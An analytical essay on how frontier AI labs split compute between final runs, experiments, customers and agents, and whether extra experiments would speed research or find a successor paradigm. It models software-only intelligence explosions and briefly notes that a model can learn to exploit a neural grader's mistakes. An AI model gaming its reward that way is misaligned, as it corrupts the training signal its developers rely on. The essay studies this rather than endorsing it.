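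OpenAI's E probably rose a great deal in 2025. Its spending on R&D compute about doubled while the cost of an hour of H100-level performance fell by a third, so it had roughly three times as much chip time for R&D as in 2024. Its flagship run also shrank. The year closely resembles the first step in the fixed-run column, whatever the reason for the smaller run.

OpenAI then used more compute for Astra's final training run, though perhaps not enough to cancel the rise in the ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute. GPT-4.5 trained on perhaps 65,000 H100s, a third of the roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents OpenAI had at the time. Huang said that Astra used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have roughly two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them are worth about 250,000 H100s. This is about 15% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.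 Customers now use a larger share of the fleet, but OpenAI's R&D chips still went from a little over twice the number in its largest run to more than three times. This comparison ignores how long each run lasted, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed for Astra.

Whitfill and Wu had no data on changes like these. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on the 3:1 ratio in OpenAI's investor documents, which makes E constant. A third also seems too low, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies nine times as much experiment compute as training compute. A constant error like that would not harm their statistical method, but they warn that their results could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

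### Competing uses for the chips

The table assumes that every chip a lab doesn't need for final runs goes to experiments. A lab would do this only if experiments were the best use for all of those chips, but several other uses are growing quickly.

The evidence is strongest that the compute goes to serving customers. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for its two main products, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems. The company shut down its video generator, Sora, and kept only the related research for robotics. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of chip time rose about 30% in 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause.

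Serving customers is also lucrative. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. If every extra megawatt earned that much, a lab would have to value its research very highly to use the chips for anything else. But $50 million is probably a peak figure, and the choice depends on what one more megawatt would earn, which could be less if it went to free users or to customers on large discounts.

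Labs have nevertheless been putting a lot of compute into R&D. The share of its compute that Anthropic used for R&D rose in the year to mid-2026, even though it couldn't meet customer demand. Dylan Patel explains this by saying that a lab can earn $50 from $10 spent on serving customers, then spend the profit on training. If he is right, chips that serve customers this year pay for more research compute next year, so the two uses compete less over several years than in any given month.

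A long stall could eventually make serving customers less valuable and give labs a stronger reason to spend on finding something new. Dwarkesh Patel argued that a lab can charge a high price only while its model is better than the alternatives. If every lab stopped improving, customers would switch to whichever was cheapest and each chip would earn less. Amodei disagreed. He expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, with models that differ enough to protect their prices.

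Longer reinforcement learning replaced some pretraining in 2025, so it is the strongest candidate for more compute. The supply of good tasks, and of simulated environments where models can practise them, limits its growth. Staff need time to design these, and more chips can't speed that up much. Brockman said that labs have been best at training models on tasks whose results can be checked perfectly, such as mathematics and programming, and that it's harder to grade a poem. He expects models to help by grading open-ended work themselves, which would also take compute.

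How useful synthetic data is depends on why pretraining gains slowed. Epoch AI names a shortage of good pretraining text as one possible limit on larger runs. If that were the cause, generated text would be more useful than before, and a lab might use much of its spare compute to produce it. Extra text would help little if larger models had stopped improving however much data they had. The public evidence comes from a small developer, Ai2, which used more than three times as many chip-hours to generate data for Olmo 3 as for the final runs, though on weaker chips. Large labs publish nothing comparable.

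AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, slightly more than the share OpenAI used for final runs in 2024. Brockman said that OpenAI is building a system to do the whole job of one of its research scientists, with people still directing it. A lab with such a system would have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. Whitfill and Wu count the chips that run AI researchers as inference compute that adds to the lab's workforce, so moving chips from experiments to AI researchers would lower E.

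A lab could also buy fewer chips. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a company that commits to a data centre expecting huge revenue in 2027 could go bankrupt if the revenue comes in 2028. A stall in pretraining gains would make that mistake more likely. But labs have shown little sign of restraint so far. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 2 gigawatts or less at the start of the year.

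Lenders haven't forced the labs to hold back either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this without a guarantee from the chip company Broadcom, but charged 8.5% interest for the added risk, compared with 5.75% on the larger part that Broadcom guaranteed.

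The contracts also limit how quickly a lab could respond if pretraining stalled. Anthropic has committed to rent the chips in that deal for five years, and some of the data centres behind it have ten-year leases. If the stall came in 2027, the chips on order would still arrive, and the lab would have to use them or find someone else to rent them.

After a few years, the fleets would probably grow more slowly anyway. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. From then on, their compute couldn't grow faster than the total, and to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware each year. In the table, a lab that stopped buying chips when its runs stopped growing would stay at 9 near-frontier experiments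 a year.

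## How much faster research goes with more parallel experiments

If a lab's compute for experiments grows tenfold and its staff stays the same, its research will speed up, but probably by much less than tenfold. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu use this one for AI research:

rate of progress = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

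A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and doubling it halves the compute the lab needs to train a model of the same capability. The rate of progress is how much A rises in a given time. K is the lab's compute for experiments, L is its researchers' labour, and F combines the two into a single amount of research effort. θ only sets the units.

The exponent φ determines whether improvements get harder to find. If φ is 1, a constant research effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, it adds the same amount every year, so A might go from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4, with growth falling from 100% to 50% to 33%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated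 text from training data.

When φ is below 1, a one-time increase in compute raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose φ is 0, A is 4, and A rises by 1 a year, or 25%. If new chips make the research 1.8 times faster, growth jumps to 45%, but it falls back to 25% when A reaches 7.2, less than two years later.

F depends on how easily compute and labour can replace each other:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

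γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a lab short of researchers can make up for it with more experiments, and a lab short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully. Below 1, the scarcer input holds everything back. At 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and extra chips without extra people are useless. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

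The last exponent, λ, is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort increases the speed by only 41%, and a lab needs four times the effort to go twice as fast.

### Why parallel tests lose value

Parallel tests often duplicate each other. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each team picks one at random to test. Ten tests will cover between nine and ten different ideas on average, but 100 tests will cover only about 63. Teams in the same lab can coordinate to avoid this, but rival labs keep their results secret and repeat each other's work.

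Labs also try their best ideas first. When OpenAI's research leaders rank 300 projects, extra chips go to projects that had ranked too low to get any, and these are less likely to work.

Some tests have to wait for the results of others. A lab that tests ten changes at once still needs another round of tests to find out which of them work together.

Long runs also limit the speed. If a reinforcement learning run takes two months, running fifty of them side by side still takes two months. More chips can shorten a single run only up to a point, because the chips spend more and more time waiting for each other. If a research project takes a year, and three months of it are runs that can't be shortened or overlapped, no number of chips can make it more than four times faster.

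Someone also has to design each experiment, fix it when it crashes and work out what the result means. A shortage of people to do this work belongs to F, because hiring would solve it. Duplicated ideas and long runs belong to λ, because they would hold back even a lab that doubled its staff and chips together.

Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate φ or λ. According to Tadepalli, data on past progress can identify only the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ). This is roughly the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Published estimates of the ratio range from about 0.8 to 4, and Tadepalli's own is 1.07. A ratio of 1 fits both a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.9 with a φ of 0.1. The λ of 0.5 in the calculations below is therefore an assumption.

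### A tenfold increase in compute

The table shows what happens if compute rises tenfold, labour stays fixed, and the two have equal weights.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in research effort F | Rise in speed, λ = 0.5 | Rise in speed with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.1 times | no limit |

In the first row, F is 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8, and it can never exceed 2, so a lab in that position gets most of the possible speedup from its first tenfold increase in compute. Even without any parallelization penalty, ten times the compute would make research only 1.8 to 4.3 times faster.

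Giving compute and researchers equal weight is also a simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that if a lab spends efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of two thirds on compute and an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase in compute would make research 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.8 times.

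### Estimating the elasticity from what labs bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. Computation became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while researchers' pay rose. If compute replaces researchers easily, labs should have bought far more of it for each employee. If it doesn't, they should have bought only a little more. In symbols:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

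H is the number of staff, w is their pay, r is the price of a FLOP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute. If σ is 2, doubling pay relative to the price of compute quadruples the compute per employee.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the periods listed in the paper add up to only 25. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers very good substitutes.

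A second version of the equation replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as its research compute relative to the size of its largest training runs. It gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but 0 is well within the margin of error and would mean that extra experiments are useless without extra people.

Estimates of how easily labs can substitute compute for researchers differ because they use different prices for compute. Over the decade, compute rose as a share of research spending and pay fell. Compute got cheaper per FLOP relative to researchers, so by that measure labs were substituting compute for researchers. But training runs grew much faster than prices fell, so the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. If compute is priced per experiment, labs spent a growing share on an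 input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they can't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

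The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but calculating the price of compute differently lowers the elasticity of substitution from above 1 to 0.89, which changes the inputs from good substitutes to weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

Whitfill and Wu admit that their data are poor. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. For many of the years studied, they estimated pay from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor, and they partly guessed which chips each lab was using.

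The biggest weakness of these estimates is the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's was about nine times its training compute. This difference affects the results only if the true ratio changed over time, and it probably did. At Ai2, the ratio of experiments to final runs rose from about 0.5 for its older models to 4.6 for Olmo 3, although the older figure is based on environmental impact and the newer one on chip-hours. If the big labs' ratio rose in the same way while compute was getting cheaper, the true elasticity for raw compute is higher than 2.58. The near-frontier estimate could be too high or too low.

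The assumption causes a more basic problem for the near-frontier estimate. It keeps the number of these experiments constant, so the data can't show what labs do when that number changes. The second version of the regression also includes training compute as a separate variable, so the research figures add no information to it. The −0.10 reflects only how headcount varied with relative pay after controlling for the size of training runs.

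The same problem undermines a test that Whitfill and Wu suggest, which is to add training compute to the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, the estimate shouldn't change. But with research compute defined as a fixed fraction of training compute, the estimate would very likely change even if the raw-compute version were correct.

Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. That seems right for the raw-compute estimate, but the other estimate seems a little weaker than "inconclusive" suggests.

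### What a pretraining stall would add

The choice between the two versions matters a lot for a lab whose pretraining gains have stalled. In the earlier example of a lab whose R&D compute triples every year, experiment compute grows 27-fold in three years if the final runs keep growing and 30-fold if they stay the same size. If research speed depends on raw compute, the stall makes research only 1% to 3% faster.

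If only near-frontier experiments count, the stall raises their number 30-fold. Without the stall, their number would not have changed. The table shows how much faster research would go after three years, with equal weights and a λ of 0.5. In two rows, the staff doubles every year, which is the low end of recent growth in total staff at frontier labs.

| After three years | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
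|---|---|---|---|
| Runs keep growing: 8 times the staff, same number of experiments | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Runs stay fixed: 8 times the staff, 30 times the experiments | 3.6 times | 3.9 times | 4.1 times |
| Runs stay fixed: same staff, 30 times the experiments | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |

If a lab keeps hiring, the stall in the size of its training runs makes research 2.2 to 2.7 times faster than if the runs had kept growing. The gain is largest when σ is low, because larger runs would have left the growing staff short of experiments. A lab that stopped hiring would gain much less.

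Faster research on algorithms would have to make up for the lost gains from scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli cites a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that forecasts time horizons if compute grows more slowly. They attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. The time horizons METR measures have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and with better algorithms alone they would double about every 285 days.

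To keep the old pace, algorithms would have to improve 2.2 times as fast, or 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast over the range Tadepalli uses for the 46%. The near-frontier version of the equation just about reaches that rate by the third year of a stall, but the raw-compute version falls far short. Reinforcement learning could also keep growing during a stall, so the lab would keep some of the gains from compute.

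Better algorithms might also add little without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest improvements depended on scale is some evidence for a milder form of this dependence. If so, a stall in the growth of training runs could speed up research while making much of it useless.

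### The compute-bottleneck debate

Most interest in σ comes from a different question, whether AI research could keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. People call a runaway version of this loop a *software-only intelligence explosion*.

Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop would accelerate, assuming an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1−γ)λ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, which they find implausible because a constant human staff could then cause an explosion without AI. With a φ of 0.6, a λ of 0.5 and equal weights, the sum is 1.1 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so the loop would accelerate only if σ is above 1.

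In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that compute need not be a bottleneck. Sceptics had used an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, taken from studies of American manufacturing. With equal weights, this means that even unlimited AI labour could make research only five or six times faster on the same chips. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, and he doubts one below 30. Unlimited expert labour could design better and smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and improve every part of the software, and most of this has no equivalent in a factory. He therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

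Davidson's formula has no parallelization penalty. With a λ of 0.5, a limit of 30 would require a σ of about 0.91, so anyone who accepts both his limit and a strong penalty should think compute is even less of a bottleneck. But this conclusion depends mostly on his intuition about the limit, which comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

Davidson's other arguments don't rely on it. The factory studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

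Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a lab with fixed compute can run more of them over time. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version addresses this, because better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. Davidson answers that for a decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

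The history is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0, unless labs were short of researchers rather than experiments all along. If σ is higher, hiring may have made up for the lost experiments. That would weaken Davidson's argument, because the shortage of experiments would have slowed progress without the new staff.

The limits he calculates also assume that compute and labour are equally scarce today. Compute has grown much faster than staff, so labs may already have more chips than their researchers can use well. If so, an extra researcher would speed up research more than the formula implies, and an extra chip would speed it up less.

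Ho and Whitfill are less optimistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If the elasticity is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, extra labour counts for only a third of research effort. This cuts the returns to software research about threefold, to below the 1 needed for an explosion. They want labs to assign compute budgets to teams at random and measure the effect. Davidson himself gives an explosion only a 10% to 40% chance, defining it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

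Tadepalli's calculation often comes out close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion, which occurs in 49% of 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs drawn at random from published ranges. But "compute" in this model means the chips that run AI researchers, so the 49% doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids choosing a formula for F by considering how much a better model increases research effort, whatever the mix of inputs. On its rough numbers, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four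 times as productive. That comes to 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the estimate is rising, and the paper doesn't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

### Asking researchers

Asking the people who run the experiments would be a much cheaper way to estimate the speedup. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

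The managers' answers would be useful for estimating λ but probably not σ. With a λ of 0.5 and equal weights, doubling both inputs makes research 41% faster whatever σ is. Doubling compute alone makes it 15% faster if σ is 0.5 and 21% faster if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those two speedups apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in compute alone would be better, because research would be 35% faster if σ is 0.5 and 108% faster if σ is 2.

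OpenAI asked its staff a related question: how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep using coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount. The Russian technology site iXBT puts the number of respondents at 101 in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

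If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic, but within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that METR found in a survey of technical workers.

The two answers also suggest how much compute matters. If losing 30% of compute is as bad as losing 40% of staff, then with a σ of 1 the weight on compute is about 0.59, close to the two thirds implied by budgets. But the answers concern hypothetical trades lasting a few months, and a team that really lost a third of its chips might find it had guessed wrong. They also can't be used to estimate σ, which would require answers about cuts of several different sizes.

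### AI agents as research labour

So far, labour has meant people, but researchers also use coding agents. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. This fits OpenAI's own figures, which show that the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day in October.

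In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the research staff worked, according to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents worked less than the staff. An agent's day is not worth as much as a person's, but the amount agents work is growing fast enough that this may matter less every month.

Whitfill and Wu add agents to the equation by redefining labour:

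L = H + A · K_inf ÷ c

K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one agent that can do a researcher's job. Better algorithms raise A, so the same chips run more agents.

If agents do nearly all the labour, a lab can use compute to increase both labour and experiments. Ten times the compute, divided between agents and experiments in the same proportions as before, raises research effort tenfold. With a λ of 0.5, research then goes 3.2 times faster, compared with 1.3 to 2.1 times faster with a fixed human staff. The elasticity no longer affects the result, so only the parallelization penalty reduces the gain.

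λ might be lower for agents than for people, because thousands of copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas.

The lab would also run fewer experiments than it could, because with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, it would use half of its R&D compute to run agents. Anthropic used about 12% for AI-driven research in one week of July 2026. OpenAI said that month that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't publish the share.

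The supply of labour is likely to grow faster than the supply of experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If σ is low, this makes extra compute for experiments much more valuable. At a σ of 0.5, ten times the compute makes research 1.3 times faster with the original staff, but 2.3 times faster if agents have already multiplied labour tenfold. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

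All this assumes that agents can do all of the research. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. With a σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour makes research effort at most about 6 times larger if agents can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times larger if they can do 90%. Progress then depends mainly on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

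OpenAI's agents are still far from doing everything. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. People had to step in during more than half of the successful longer tasks in the six months to July. The success rate also varies a lot by type of work:

| Task | Success rate |
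|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents are best at the work that grows as a lab runs more experiments at once, such as monitoring runs and answering questions about broken ones. This should ease the shortage of people to supervise experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company had also gained a lot of compute since it began counting in January 2025. An agent that notices a failing run early also saves computing time, which is one way labour can replace compute.

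The low success rate on code for running models is a little surprising, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. However, the rates don't measure ability alone. OpenAI warns that staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

The trends forecasters use may also overstate agents' progress. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task agents could handle at an 80% success rate in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Tadepalli's estimate of how fast the human tasks shrink relies on that trend, so it may be too optimistic.

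Agents have helped much less with ideas. The staff OpenAI interviewed said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. Specialists in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, and only some pretraining specialists said they had developed solutions together with an agent. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

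## Whether more experiments would find a successor sooner

The speedups in the previous section come from making today's methods more efficient. Finding a successor to those methods is much rarer, and it has happened too few times for anyone to fit an equation to it. The two most useful cases are the Transformer and the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1.

Finding a new paradigm takes three steps. Someone has to have the idea. Researchers then need a *demonstration*, a test at moderate scale that convinces other people in the field. Finally, a lab has to scale the method up until it beats the best existing models.

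Extra compute helps differently at each step. Having an idea takes almost none, though a surprising experimental result can prompt one. Demonstrating the idea takes as much compute as the smallest test in which it visibly works, which can be very little or a great deal. Scaling it up always takes a lot, and a lab usually has to divert chips from other work.

### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained the first Transformers at Google on one machine with eight P100 chips (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. Barnett estimates that all the training in the paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at 25% utilization could do that in about two days, for around $90.

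The idea came from a weakness in the networks of the time, which processed a sentence one word after another, so chips couldn't work on all of it at once. Many of them also used *attention*, which lets a model draw on any other word directly. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed keeping the attention and dropping the sequential part. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working versions, Noam Shazeer contributed several central parts, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". The group also credits new software, mostly by Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, with speeding up its research enormously.

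The demonstration was easy to interpret because the Transformer outperformed earlier systems at small scale. On English to German translation, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translations match human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.4 after using 23 times as much training compute.

The $90 leaves out failed variants and earlier work, but even 100 times that is only $9,000. More chips might have let the group try its variants sooner, but it could hardly have been short of them, since Google had far more than eight.

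Refining the Transformer took much more compute than inventing it. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) tuned the design for translating English into Czech. Its experiments took roughly four years of chip time, about 50 times as much as the larger Transformer's training run. In 2019, an automated search for a better variant used the equivalent of 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100s, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). The larger Transformer trained for 84 hours on the same kind of machine.

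### Reasoning models at OpenAI

A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, described how the company developed reasoning models.

Brown had earlier built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, and found that letting such a program think before acting could help as much as making its model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Language models at the time answered instantly. In late 2021, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that human-level AI was probably far away because nobody knew how to make language models reason in a general way. Sutskever agreed that general reasoning was necessary but thought it might not be that hard to achieve. He and others at OpenAI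 were already working on it.

The results improved gradually, and Brown became convinced in October or November 2023. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. The demonstration therefore took at least two years, and scaling up took less than one.

During those two years, Brown says, the vast majority of OpenAI's resources went into scaling pretraining. Many colleagues who worked on reinforcement learning had a different goal. They wanted models that learned more from less data, because they expected to run out of training text before they ran out of chips. More chips would have let them try more variations, but they may not have known which ones to try. Brown does say, though, that experiments became easier as the models got faster and more capable.

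Compute became a constraint once the results looked good. OpenAI had fewer chips in 2023 than it does now, so scaling up the new method meant taking them from other work. Brown recalls arguments about whether to do this. One colleague who left for a competing lab before the announcement thought OpenAI was overrating the method. After the announcement, that lab reorganised its research around the method.

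A pretraining stall would probably help most at this point, because a lab could use the spare chips to scale up several half-convincing methods without first agreeing on which is best.

Running more experiments could also spread a lab's chips too thinly. A host of the Latent Space podcast repeated an explanation from David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, for why Google was slow to build large language models. By Luan's account, Google had divided its chips among its researchers, and nobody could pool enough of them for one large project. The host also recalled emails from OpenAI's early years in which Sutskever argued that one big experiment was worth much more than a hundred small ones.

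OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the reinforcement learning for o1 or o3 took. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts o1's total at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but calls this a speculative guess. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute, so it can't show how much. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI's first reasoning models, 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, is no more precise.

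The time models spend on a problem roughly indicates how far the method has scaled. According to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. A later model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and systems in 2026 work for days or weeks.

### What DeepSeek-R1 took

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. It first trained R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, and then trained R1, adding some human-edited examples to make the reasoning readable.

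*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of training R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, R1 took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and further work took about 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a figure Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported from the version in *Nature*. Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 19 times as many chip-hours.

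Before DeepSeek published these numbers, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million, using the length of the model's answers and a guess at how many it produced per training step. That was more than three times the cost DeepSeek reported, even though DeepSeek had already published a lot about the method. Estimates for o1 could easily be further off, because OpenAI published far less about it.

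The $294,000 also leaves out trial runs and failures. DeepSeek abandoned two approaches early on, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). One searched through possible reasoning steps much as a chess program searches through moves, but language offers far more possibilities at each step, and the search could get stuck. DeepSeek also chose to check R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules rather than a neural network, because a model can learn to exploit a neural grader's mistakes.

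R1 is better evidence about the cost of scaling up than about discovery. DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is roughly right, other labs already had the compute for a demonstration but lacked the knowledge that the approach would work.

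Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's answers, which would make it a copy. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that he couldn't completely rule this out, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek's recipe didn't need OpenAI's data.

### Whether the method needed a strong base model

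Brown thinks reasoning methods would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. He compares this to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. DeepSeek's early experiments support his view. Reinforcement learning failed on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and worked on larger ones, including one with about 30 billion that DeepSeek tried before V3.

Epoch AI explains that a strong base model gets rewards more often at the start of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had R1-Zero make 16 attempts at each question. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81% chance of solving a question at least once, which gives the training procedure something to reinforce. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand has less than a 2% chance and will learn almost nothing.

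Size alone doesn't decide it, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model and includes scores on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest:

| Base model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
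| Xiaomi's MiMo, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning, two recipes | 36.7% and 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5% |

Xiaomi's small model beat a Qwen model more than four times its size that was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it slightly outperformed a model of its own size trained on R1's answers. Better pretraining data probably explains much of this. A small model from 2025 is also much stronger than one of the same size from 2021, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI could have built o1 several years earlier. According to Latent Space, the idea that o1 needed a GPT-4-level model is a hypothesis that nobody has tested by removing that step.

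If the successor also needs a better base model than any lab has, extra experiments won't find it. A pretraining stall would then free chips for the search but slow improvement in the models the search depends on.

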